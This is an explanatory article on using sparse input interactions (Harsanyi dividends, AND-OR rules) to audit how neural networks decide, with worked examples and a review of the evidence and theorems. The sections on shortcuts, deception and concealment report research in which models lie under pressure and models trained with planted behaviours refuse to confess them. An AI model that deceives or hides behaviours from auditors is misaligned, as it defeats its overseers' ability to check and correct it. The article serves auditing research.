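# Can sparse interactions between inputs show an auditor how a neural network decides?

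## What is an interaction between inputs, and what does an auditor need to know?

In machine learning, an interaction between inputs is the part of a model's output that appears only when several pieces of the input are present together. For example, "never" and "fails" each make a film review sound worse, but the phrase "never fails" makes it sound better. A neural network is a model that turns an input into an output using a very large number of learned numerical weights. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision just by reading its weights, so researchers have built methods that describe its behaviour in more readable terms. Measuring interactions is one of these methods.

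An auditor here is anyone who must judge from outside whether a model decides for acceptable reasons, such as a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, a regulator, or a safety team examining a chatbot before its release. The most ambitious claim about what interactions could offer an auditor comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) say that a small set of interactions, acting as AND and OR rules, reproduces a trained network's output on a given input. The definitions behind that claim are simple enough to work through by hand.

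### Masked inputs and the output score

A researcher divides an input into n parts, which may be words, sentences, patches of an image or columns of a table, then hides some of them, runs the network again and compares the outputs. A network cannot receive "nothing" in a given position, so the researcher replaces each hidden part with an uninformative baseline value. The result is called a masked input. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the average value of each variable as the baseline for tables and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. For text, researchers usually substitute a placeholder token. Since each part is either visible or masked, an input with n parts has 2^n masked versions, counting the untouched original and the version with everything hidden.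 Ten parts give 1,024 versions and twenty give about a million.

An auditor has to turn the network's answer to each masked version of the input into a single number, v(S), which is the output score when only the parts in the set S are visible. For a classifier, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. This score is zero when p is one half, rises as p approaches 1 and falls as p approaches 0. For a chatbot that writes free text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scores how probable the model's original answer remains after the masking.

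Every later calculation uses only these 2^n numbers. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) therefore argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that choosing v matters more than choosing the formula applied to it, because no way of dividing up a badly chosen score can fix it.

### One score per part

The most common explanations, called first-order attributions, give each part of the input its own score. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. When it is applied to a neural network, the players are the parts of the input and the winnings are the output score.

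To compute it, start with every part masked and reveal the parts one at a time in some order. Each time, note how much v changes. The Shapley value of a part is the average change it brings over all n! possible orders:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [ v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i) ]

The values of all the parts add up to v(everything) − v(nothing), so the explanation attributes all of that difference to the parts. This property, called efficiency or completeness, is a large part of the appeal of Shapley values. SHAP, a widely used software method, computes or estimates them.

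### The Harsanyi dividend

An interaction index gives scores to sets of parts as well as to single ones. The index at the centre of the Shanghai group's work is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. For a set S it is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every set T contained in S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S, also called the order of the interaction. The alternating signs look odd at first, but they only do some bookkeeping. For one part, the formula gives v(a) − v(nothing). For two, it gives v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing), which is what the pair does beyond what each part does alone. For three parts it removes the three single effects and the three pair effects, and keeps what is left. The dividend of a set is always the effect that its smaller subsets do not already account for.

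Mathematicians call the same quantity the Möbius coefficient. Ren and Li's group reads it as an AND rule, which fires only when all its parts are visible. Ren and colleagues give the example of "take it easy", where the three words jointly mean "calm down" and masking any one of them removes the effect. This reading works because the dividends of the rules that fire add up to the score. For every masked version of the input, v(S) equals the sum of the dividends of all sets contained in S, including the empty set, whose dividend is v(nothing).

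### "Never fails" worked through

Kang and Butler's running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". If we keep the other words fixed and treat "never" and "fails" as the only two parts, a sentiment classifier might give the scores below. The numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.

| Visible words | Output score v | Dividend I |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 |
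| "fails" | −1 | −1 |
| both | +1 | +3 |

The dividend of the pair is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = 3. The dividends give three rules: "never" subtracts 1 from the film's score, "fails" subtracts 1, and having both words adds another 3. These sum to +1, the model's output when both words are present.

A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over all the orders in which the words can be added. If "never" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to −1, a change of −1. If it comes second, it moves the score from −1 to +1, a change of +2. The average is +0.5, and by symmetry "fails" also gets +0.5. Splitting every dividend equally among its members also gives the Shapley values, which for each word here is −1 + 3/2 = +0.5.

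So the single scores make both words look mildly positive. Anyone who reads only those scores would expect the review to stay positive, at about +0.5, after one of the words is deleted, but it drops to −1. Kang and colleagues report a similar mismatch. In their example, single-word methods assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although masking "never" turns the classifier's prediction negative.

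A classifier in which each word adds +0.5 by itself, with no interaction, would also have Shapley values of +0.5 and +0.5. From these per-word scores alone, an auditor can't tell whether a network has learned the double negative or treats "fails" as praise.

Researchers measure this kind of failure with faithfulness, usually reported as R², which compares an explanation's predictions with the real scores across masked inputs. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always guessing the average score, and a negative value is worse than that guess. The Shapley values have an R² of −0.64 when used to predict the scores of the four versions in the table. The best possible formula with one weight per word and a constant reaches only 0.18, while the dividends reach 1.

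That last figure is not impressive yet, because four dividends can reproduce any four scores. Li and Zhang, who belong to the group that proposed the method, raise the concern that the decomposition might be "just a mathematical transformation" that corresponds to nothing the network has learned. The decomposition is informative only if a few of the 2^n dividends account for nearly all of the network's score, which has to be tested by experiment.

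Different sets of rules can also produce the same scores. The full AND-OR model of Zhang and colleagues also allows OR rules, which fire when at least one of their parts is visible. If each word has a weight of +2 and the pair has an OR rule of −3, one visible word yields 2 − 3 = −1, both yield 2 + 2 − 3 = +1, and neither yields 0. These are the same four scores as before, but now each word counts in the film's favour. Because the scores alone can't determine which account to use, the Shanghai group prefers the mix of AND and OR rules that leaves the fewest large weights, though the two accounts tie in this small example.

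In a less artificial example, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*) gave GPT-4o mini, by now an old OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem edited to make the right answer obvious. It answered correctly 8% of the time. SHAP highlighted the individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. Their interaction method identified both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. Changing four words is a bigger edit than changing two, so the comparison somewhat favors the interaction method. Still, an auditor who relied on SHAP's scores for individual words would have tried the wrong fix.

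### Circuit analysis

The main alternative to both approaches is to look inside the network. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit as the part of a model's computation that remains after discarding whatever was irrelevant to the output. To find one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is built from units called features, which match recognisable concepts more often than the network's own neurons do. The researchers then graph which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and test the graph by altering features in the original model and observing the effects. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, language models first recall the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin.

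An interaction analysis of the same question might find a large joint effect of "capital" and "Dallas". It could not list Texas, because Texas is not in the question. But it only requires the ability to run masked inputs and get a score back, not access to the network's internals. Many outside auditors can only query the network in this way.

### Shortcuts and deception

One of the two faults that most worry auditors is the shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts by their consequences, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, focus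 on the cause, which is that the cue has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data. Their example is a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If most patients from that hospital are ill, a network can score well by reading the tag. They add that only someone who knows the subject can make the final judgment on whether a cue is spurious; it can't be determined from the network's properties.

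Deception is output meant to create a belief that the model's own internal information contradicts. This wording follows *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which adapts a definition from psychology and describes deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Applying that definition requires a way to identify what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, and counts a lie when its statement under pressure differs from that answer. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one is inaccurate but not deceptive.

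Methods that look only at outputs have difficulty distinguishing a lie from an honest error, because both can be the same sentence. *Rift* (2026) compares a model that learned the truth in honest training but states a falsehood with a "naive liar", which was trained to give the same wrong answers without ever having had the honest training. Since both models give the same wrong answers, the wrongness of those answers can't explain any difference between them.

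### Five tests for an explanation

An explanation can be mathematically tidy and still be useless to an auditor. Five tests cover most of what an auditor needs.

The *prediction* test asks whether the explanation lets the auditor predict the model's output on the inputs that matter. Faithfulness on masked inputs is a start, but real inputs don't contain placeholder tokens. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know what happens if their income rises. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies first-order attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are complete (the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the baseline) and linear (if the model is a plain sum of separate terms, each input's score depends only on its own term). It proves that for networks of even moderate complexity,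 using these scores to tell whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing. This is because one can keep the network's behaviour near the input fixed and change it far away, where the baseline lies, to give the scores any value. The theorem covers only the worst case, but the paper also finds failures on eight standard datasets. It recommends querying the model directly on the changes of interest. Interaction methods query the model many times, but on masked inputs, so good faithfulness does not by itself show that they can predict the effect of a higher income.

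Next, the explanation should show whether the network reached a right answer for the right reason. This is the *reasons* test, and accuracy figures don't measure it. Adebayo and Muelly cite a network for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. A method that raises false alarms is also a poor guide. Adebayo and colleagues found that first-order attributions sometimes pointed to a spurious cue in networks that made no use of it.

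The *discovery* test is whether an explanation can reveal a cause that nobody thought to look for, which is harder than confirming a suspicion. In the same 2022 paper, 200 people judged whether an image classifier was fit for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped them find the fault when the researchers had not told them which spurious cues to watch for. Later work aims at discovery. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes it a design requirement that nobody should have to mark the shortcut in advance. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the stretches of sound that drove a classifier's decisions, had AI models caption them and collect the recurring themes, and gave the list to a human. One theme was laughter, which the classifier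 was using to detect applause.

Every such search, though, can find only what its vocabulary can express. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and writes each candidate as a true-or-false expression that a computer can check against the text, so it misses shortcuts of topic or style. In a search for interactions, the vocabulary is the list of parts into which the input is divided. If the parts are words, the search will not identify a cue in the page layout as a layout cue.

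An explanation passes the *transfer* test if it lets the auditor predict what the model will do in other cases. A set of dividends describes only one input, and other inputs generally trigger other rules. Explanations can also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

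The last issue is *concealment*, or whether the explanation holds up when training has taught the model to hide something. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models to test this. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company, and was then trained further not to confess to it. Which auditing tools worked depended heavily on how the model had been trained, so success against one kind of concealment is weak evidence of success against another.

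Few audits need all five. Someone who contests a single decision, such as a refused loan or a diagnosis, needs prediction mainly for cases close to their own, and needs to know whether the reason for the decision was valid. An audit of a whole model before a hospital buys it depends much more on discovery and transfer, because the buyer does not know which shortcuts the model might use, and future patients will differ from past ones. The reasons test still applies, but across many patients.

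When the auditor suspects that a model has a hidden aim, concealment and discovery matter most. Transfer matters too, because the behaviour may appear only in situations the auditor has not tried. An excellent prediction score on ordinary inputs is of little use in that kind of audit, because a model with a hidden aim may behave on those inputs exactly as a model without one would.

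## What is the evidence that networks rely on a few interactions?

Dividends match any set of scores exactly, so that match isn't evidence that a network relies on a few interactions. Quanshi Zhang's group claims that a few dozen interactions, out of a thousand or more possible ones, account for nearly all of a trained network's output on an input, and that many of these interactions recur on other inputs and in other networks. The group ran every experiment described below, some with co-authors from other institutions. Outside the group, Kang, Butler and their colleagues have built search methods on a similar assumption, and these methods would predict badly if the assumption were wrong.

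### From sparse concepts to symbolic patterns

The wording of the claim has changed over five years. In 2021 Ren and colleagues called interactions "causal patterns" and "interactive concepts", and found that 10 to 100 of them could approximate the output of most of the networks they tried. Those networks were small by today's standards, and they classified sentences by sentiment or grammar, recognised digits and faces, or made predictions from tables.

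Li and Zhang (2023) tested whether the interactions could properly be called "concepts". In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not yet regard the interactions as faithful primitives of a network, because nothing guaranteed that a second network would share them.

Zhang and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim in their August 2026 synthesis. They say that sparse symbolic interactions emerge across a broad class of networks and tasks when two mathematical conditions hold, and that most trained networks meet these conditions on most inputs. But they also concede that AND and OR rules are only one possible way to represent what a network does, and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes. An auditor should therefore treat the interactions only as a compact description of the network's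 behaviour under masking.

### How the AND-OR model is fitted

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes the procedure that the group still uses, with small changes.

1. Choose about ten parts of the input and leave everything else visible throughout. For text, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, pick ten meaningful words from the prompt. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer of the network into a grid of 25 blocks and use the ten most active.
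2. Run the network on all the masked versions (1,024 for ten parts) and record v(S) for each.
3. Split every score into an AND share, v_and(S) = ½v(S) + p(S), and an OR share, v_or(S) = ½v(S) − p(S). The shares add up to v(S) whatever p(S) is, so the researcher has 1,024 numbers to set freely.
4. Compute the weights. The AND weights are the ordinary dividends of v_and. The OR weights come from the same alternating sum, run over the parts that are hidden: I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v_or(all parts except T), summed over every T contained in S.
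5. Adjust the numbers p(S) until the absolute values of all the AND and OR weights have the smallest possible total. Minimising a total of this kind drives many weights to zero. To drive out more of them, the researcher tolerates a small error in each score. The limit was 5% of the gap between v(everything) and v(nothing) in the 2023 note, and 2% of the average gap in the 2026 synthesis.

The "never fails" example shows what the last step does. Its scores are 0 with neither word visible, −1 with either alone, and +1 with both. The first two rows below are the sets of rules already worked out for these scores, and the third is a new set that fits them equally well.

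| Rules | "never" | "fails" | both (AND) | either (OR) | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dividends | −1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 5 |
| OR in place of AND | +2 | +2 | 0 | −3 | 7 |
| Smallest total | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 3 |

The procedure selects the last row, which needs only two rules: the presence of either word lowers the score by 1, and the presence of both raises it by 2. This is arguably the most natural reading of the phrase, and neither word has its own weight any longer. An auditor given the first row would instead have read that "never" counts against the film by itself.

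In 2021 Ren and colleagues used plain dividends and deleted the weak ones without refitting the rest, because they thought freely optimised effects would lack a clear meaning. The newer procedure allows some optimisation to make the lists shorter.

A longer input gives the optimiser many more possible solutions, and Chen and colleagues found that the result can then depend on where it starts. They took one BERT model (an early language model from Google) and one sentence from a set of film reviews, and ran the fit twice on the same masked scores, with different starting values of p. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%.

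Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two lists to two local minima with similar totals. However, the total strength is a convex function of the numbers p(S), so it has no separate local minima where an optimiser could get stuck. Either the two lists are tied or nearly tied for simplicity, or at least one run stopped too early. A longer run would fix early stopping, but if the lists are tied, an auditor cannot use the scores to choose between them. Some of the disagreement may be over effects too small to matter, because a list of 100 includes quite weak interactions.

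Chen and colleagues address this problem by analyzing several networks trained for the same task together and looking for the split that makes the same interactions strong in all of them. They report that this makes the extracted interactions much more consistent across networks. It also means that the explanation is no longer about one network alone, because the list of interactions for each network depends on which others the researcher chose to compare it with.

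### How many interactions are salient?

In 2023, Li and Zhang tested networks trained on tic-tac-toe boards, Wi-Fi signal strengths, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and three-dimensional shapes. They counted an interaction as salient if its strength exceeded 5% of that of the strongest interaction on the same input. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions, and the rest had strengths close to zero.

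Zhang and colleagues repeated the count in 2026 on larger networks. They tested four standard convolutional image recognisers with 1,000 photographs; language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families, with up to 14 billion weights, on 100 sentences; and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional objects from clouds of points. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network, out of 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions (1,024 for PointNet, whose inputs had nine parts instead of ten). These figures resemble those of 2023, but the two counts are not strictly comparable because the cut-off changed to 2% of the average gap between the full and the fully masked score.

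The number of interactions did not grow noticeably as networks went from half a billion to 14 billion weights. This is interesting because a bigger model could plausibly combine its inputs in many more ways. But the comparison always used ten input parts. If larger models do better because they connect hundreds of words across a long document, a test with ten words from one sentence would miss that.

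Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and used them to predict the network's score on every masked version. The R² was 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across models.

Some of this sparsity comes from the method, which is designed to produce small weights and uses 2,048 of them to describe 1,024 scores. But the method can't explain all of it. If the 1,024 scores were unrelated to one another, no choice of 100 rules would predict them this well, because 100 weights are too few to record that many independent values. The scores of real networks must therefore have a lot of structure.

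The R² does not measure how much of that structure consists of interactions. If a network's score rises smoothly as more words become visible, ten single-word weights and a constant may already predict it fairly well. Suppose they reached an R² of 0.95 on some input. The other 90 rules would then add less than 0.05 to the R². An R² of 0.997 is evidence for interactions only to the extent that simpler formulas fit the same scores less well.

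The 2021 paper also tests the method on networks trained to reproduce known rules. Ren and colleagues wrote functions such as y = x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6, where each input is 0 or 1 and each product is an AND rule. They trained five-layer networks on these functions and then extracted the strongest interactions. The extracted and true rules overlapped by 97% to 98%, measured as the number of rules in both lists divided by the number in either. So when a network has learned a function made of a few AND and OR rules, the method finds nearly all of them. The test can't show that networks trained on photographs or ordinary text have learned such functions.

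### Do the same interactions recur on other inputs?

If the decomposition were only arithmetic, there would be little reason to expect the interactions found on one input to reappear on others. Li and Zhang tested whether they do by compiling a dictionary of the interactions most often salient across inputs of one category, then measuring what share of each input's salient interactions it covered. For this test, they raised the cut-off for salience to 10% of the strongest interaction. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 entries usually covered more than 60% to 80% of an input's salient interactions.

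They also checked whether a recurring interaction pushes in the same direction each time. For each interaction, they took the inputs on which it was salient and calculated the share on which it had its more common sign, positive or negative. The average was usually above 0.8. The minimum possible share is 0.5, because the more common sign always covers at least half the inputs, so 0.8 is 60% of the way from the minimum to perfect consistency.

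In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a network that detects eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For PointNet on motorbikes from ShapeNet, a library of 3D objects, the figure was 68.7%. They used 50 faces and 100 motorbikes, and hand-marked nine parts on each, such as "left eye" and "nose" or "front wheel" and "seat".

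Marking the parts by hand matters because an interaction can recur across inputs only if its parts mean the same thing in each. The top left corners of two photographs, for example, can show unrelated things. For free text, where each prompt has different words, it isn't obvious what could serve as a shared dictionary.

With nine parts there are about a thousand possible AND and OR interactions, and 100 picked at random would cover roughly a tenth of the salient ones, so 83.0% is far above chance. A harder comparison would be a dictionary written without looking at the network. Nine parts form 36 pairs, so a list of every single part, every AND pair and every OR pair has just 81 entries. If most salient interactions involve one or two parts, that list would also have high coverage. The descriptions of both studies also suggest that the researchers measured each dictionary's coverage on the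 same inputs they used to compile it, and coverage of new inputs would probably be somewhat lower.

The most persuasive evidence in the 2023 paper may be the cases where Li and Zhang deliberately made transfer fail. They assigned random labels to a growing share of the Wi-Fi training examples and trained a new network each time. As the share grew, the dictionaries covered less and the signs became less consistent. The same happened when they blended random noise into the inputs. In a third case, the training images had a colour shortcut, and the networks largely stopped using interactions between patches. The weights still added up exactly to the output in all of these networks, as they must. So recurrence, unlike the exact match, falls when there is less of a pattern to learn.

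### Do different networks learn the same interactions?

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Some pairs had the same design but different random starting weights, and others had different designs. They measured what fraction of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. The fraction was about 0.5 with the usual cut-off, which includes interactions with at least 5% of the strength of the strongest, and rose to as much as 0.95 with a cut-off of 30%. For random sets of the same size, it was usually below 0.05.

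Most of the strongest interactions therefore appear in both networks, while an ordinary salient interaction in one has closer to an even chance of appearing in the other. The 2021 paper gives a lower figure because Ren and colleagues used a stricter measure, which compared the sizes of all the effects instead of only checking whether an interaction passed a threshold in both networks. On that scale, where 1 means identical, pairs of normally trained five-layer networks scored between about 0.25 and 0.40. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, raised the similarity to between 0.45 and 0.63.

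For language models, the main evidence is the June 2026 study by Lou and colleagues. They compared models including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and several older ones, using 20 passages of financial text and 20 from Wikipedia. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and analysed how each arrived at the same next word. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign.

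Shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction among the more advanced models, including models from different companies. BERT, RoBERTa and Falcon, which are older or weaker, had less in common with the others. Lou and colleagues suggest that language models may be converging on a common set of patterns as they improve.

The percentage compares net effects, so it can understate the role of unshared interactions when their effects cancel. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to the score, while the unshared ones add 10 and subtract 9. The net effects are 3 and 1, so the measure gives 75%, even though unshared interactions make up 19 of the 22 units of strength. The unshared effects also largely cancelled in the data from Lou and colleagues, who found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 unshared ones.

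They regard the cancelling interactions as noise, which may be right. But these interactions cancel on the complete prompt, and if someone hides a few words, some interactions stop firing and the rest may no longer cancel out. An auditor who wants to know how the model would respond to a changed prompt can't discard them just because they add up to little on the original.

The choice of target word probably also helped the models agree, because the researchers analysed a word that both models in each pair ranked highly. Two models that favour the same answer are more likely to share reasons than two that disagree, and an auditor often cares most about the disagreements. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied single words instead of long answers, and that they tested no large or closed models. The "advanced" models here have 8 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest systems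 now in public use. The research also has a commercial side, since one co-author lists an affiliation with SymTrustAI, which offers an AI diagnostic platform.

### Simple interactions come first in training

An interaction that reflects a real regularity should also appear in a network trained on different examples of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs, in half and trained a copy of the same image recogniser on each half. They called a salient interaction in the first network generalisable if it was also salient, with the same sign, in the second.

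The result depended strongly on order. More than 70% of the effect of single parts was generalisable, but only 32.75% of the effect of interactions among six parts was. Over all orders, the figure was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones, so most of the interaction strength in the finished network was specific to the half of the data it was trained on. This weakens the case for reading each salient interaction as a piece of knowledge. The synthesis nevertheless presents the finding as support for the approach, on the grounds that interactions can show which parts of a network's behaviour are reliable.

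Agreement between networks declines with order partly because there are more possible sets to choose from. Ten parts form ten sets of one and 210 sets of six, so two networks are almost certain to agree on many of the single parts but much less likely to agree by chance on a particular set of six.

The group connects this decline to a two-phase account of training. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked interactions in image, text and three-dimensional-shape networks throughout training. A network with random weights has mostly medium-order interactions, which involve about half of the input's parts. In the first phase, these fade and low-order interactions grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of increasingly high order. This phase begins at about the time when the gap between performance on the training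 data and performance on new data starts to widen, which is the usual sign that a network has begun to overfit, or memorise its training examples.

Ren and colleagues also derive this sequence mathematically. They assume that a network in training behaves as if its outputs contained random noise that gradually decreases. The dividend of a set T is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^|T| scores, so if every score has independent noise with variance σ², the dividend has noise with variance 2^|T|σ². This means combining four scores for a pair of inputs and 64 for a set of six. High-order interactions are therefore much harder to learn while the noise is strong.

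To turn this into a prediction, they treat learning as a regression in which the network tries to match its own final interactions, w\*, in spite of the noise. The best it can do at noise level σ² is

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ · diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w\*,

where J is a table of ones and zeros recording which rules fire on which masked versions, and c lists the noise variances 2^|T|σ². The formula is a form of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting weights while penalising large ones, and here the penalty doubles with each part added to a rule. As σ² falls, the penalty loosens and higher orders come through. At σ² = 0 the result is exactly w\*.

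The predicted distributions over orders matched the measured ones well in the second phase. But Ren and colleagues took w\* from the finished network and chose σ² at each stage to give the best match. If training does resemble fading noise, the theory explains why networks would learn simple interactions before complex ones. It can't be used to predict which interactions a network will learn, because it needs w\* from the finished network.

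In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the interactions present just before overfitting are steadily weaker at higher orders, whereas those that appear during overfitting are strongest at medium orders. Random effects would give roughly the second pattern, since ten parts form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. This supports the idea that much of what a network adds late in training is close to noise. But an auditor can't separate out that noise by order alone, because some generalisable interactions also have medium order.

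### Fine-tuning

Companies adapt a finished language model to a new job through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on examples of the answers they want. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed the interactions in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models during SFT on data covering emotions in online comments, legal reasoning and general instructions.

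One study of fine-tuned language models sorted interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added. Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mainly high-order, their positive and negative effects cancelled almost completely, and hardly any appeared in a second language model of a different design. The preserved interactions were simpler, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with the second model. The models then began to add many new high-order interactions, while the gap between training and test performance widened. These new interactions also cancelled out and were mostly not shared with the second model. The study concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes noise and rarely teaches reliable new patterns, and that developers could watch the interactions to decide when to stop training.

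One supporting test is weaker than it looks. The researchers predicted the target word from each group of interactions separately, and the preserved group did better than the removed group or the late additions. But interactions whose effects cancel would do poorly in this test even if each one were meaningful, because their effects add up to log odds near zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half.

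The way this study identifies noise is a bigger problem for auditors. It counts an interaction as generalisable only if another model has it too, so it would class as noise anything that one model has learned correctly and the other has not, as well as any behaviour that someone had deliberately planted. An unrelated model would be unlikely to share the hidden behaviours of the AuditBench models, for instance. A filter that keeps only interactions that models share could make an ordinary model's explanation more stable, but in a model with a hidden aim it could remove the rules the auditor was looking for.

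## What do the sparsity theorems prove?

If a trained network's output on an input depends on only a few dozen interactions, there should be a reason. Quanshi Zhang's group has published theorems on universal matching, which means that the interactions add up to the network's score on every masked version of the input, and on sparsity, which limits how many interactions can be salient. Matching holds for any function, so the empirical claim depends entirely on sparsity. The sparsity theorems require assumptions and a quantity that researchers can only get by measuring it.

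### Matching holds for any function

The dividend of a set T is an alternating sum of the scores of T's subsets. Suppose we add up the dividends of every set contained in S. Each score v(L) then turns up once for every set T that lies between L and S. If S has r more parts than L, there are C(r, m) such sets with m parts more than L, and v(L) enters each of them with the sign (−1)^m. Its total weight is

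Σ (−1)^m · C(r, m) = (1 − 1)^r, summed over m from 0 to r.

This is zero unless r = 0, which means that L is S itself. Every other score cancels, and v(S) remains.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this proof. No step uses any property of a network, so the result holds even for random scores. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) states the general fact in terms of linear algebra. The AND functions form a basis, so any assignment of numbers to on/off patterns is a weighted sum of ANDs. With ten parts, the weights are the 1,024 unknowns in a system of 1,024 equations that has exactly one solution.

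The match is therefore as exact for an untrained network as for a trained one, and the medium-order interactions that the group found in untrained networks are roughly what chance would produce.

Ren and colleagues' comparison of untrained and trained networks is useful, but an auditor would want a more direct control. They rescale the interaction strengths at each stage of training, so their plots show how strength is spread over the orders, not how many interactions it would take to predict the scores. A more direct control would report the number of salient interactions and the R² of the 100 strongest for both the untrained and the trained network.

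### What the 2023 theorem assumes

The sparsity theorem is about averages. Let u(S) = v(S) − v(nothing), and let ū(m) be the average of u over all masked versions with exactly m parts visible. With ten parts, ū(2) averages 45 versions. Ren and colleagues assume the following:

1. No interaction involves more than a certain number of parts.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m rises. On average, the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
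3. Masking does limited damage. For any m′ smaller than m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

On average, half of the parts must keep at least 50% of the score when p = 1, but only 35% when p = 1.5. In three language models, p was around 0.9 to 1.5.

The first assumption guarantees more sparsity when the cap is lower. With a cap of three parts out of ten, only 176 of the 1,024 sets could have an effect, so most of the sparsity would come directly from this assumption. But in their test on real networks, the researchers set the cap at nine parts, which excludes only one set. Any further sparsity there has to come from the other assumptions.

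The third assumption is stricter than it looks. A "network" that consists of one AND rule for two parts has an average score of 0 with one part visible and 1/45 with two parts visible, because one pair in 45 triggers the rule. No value of p can satisfy the assumption here, so this function doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, even though it is one of the sparsest imaginable. A network can therefore be sparse for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. This isn't an error in the proof, because the conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary.

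### Cancellation

Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k, with positive and negative ones offsetting each other. A given set of k parts falls entirely within a random choice of m visible parts with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m, k)/C(n, k), summed over k.

Under the assumptions, ū(m) lies between 0 and m^p · ū(1). The sums A(k) can therefore grow no faster than roughly a power of n, while the number of possible sets grows as 2^n.

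But A(k) is a net figure. A thousand strong interactions could hide behind a small A(k) if half of them pushed up and half pushed down. To get from the net figure to a count, Ren and colleagues introduce η(k), the net sum of order k divided by the total of its absolute values. If τ is the threshold for salience, then

number of salient interactions of order k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

η is defined so that dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives the total strength of order k. So for anyone who has measured η, the bound is the total strength divided by the threshold. The same bound holds for any list of non-negative numbers. If they add up to 100, for example, at most 20 of them can be 5 or more.

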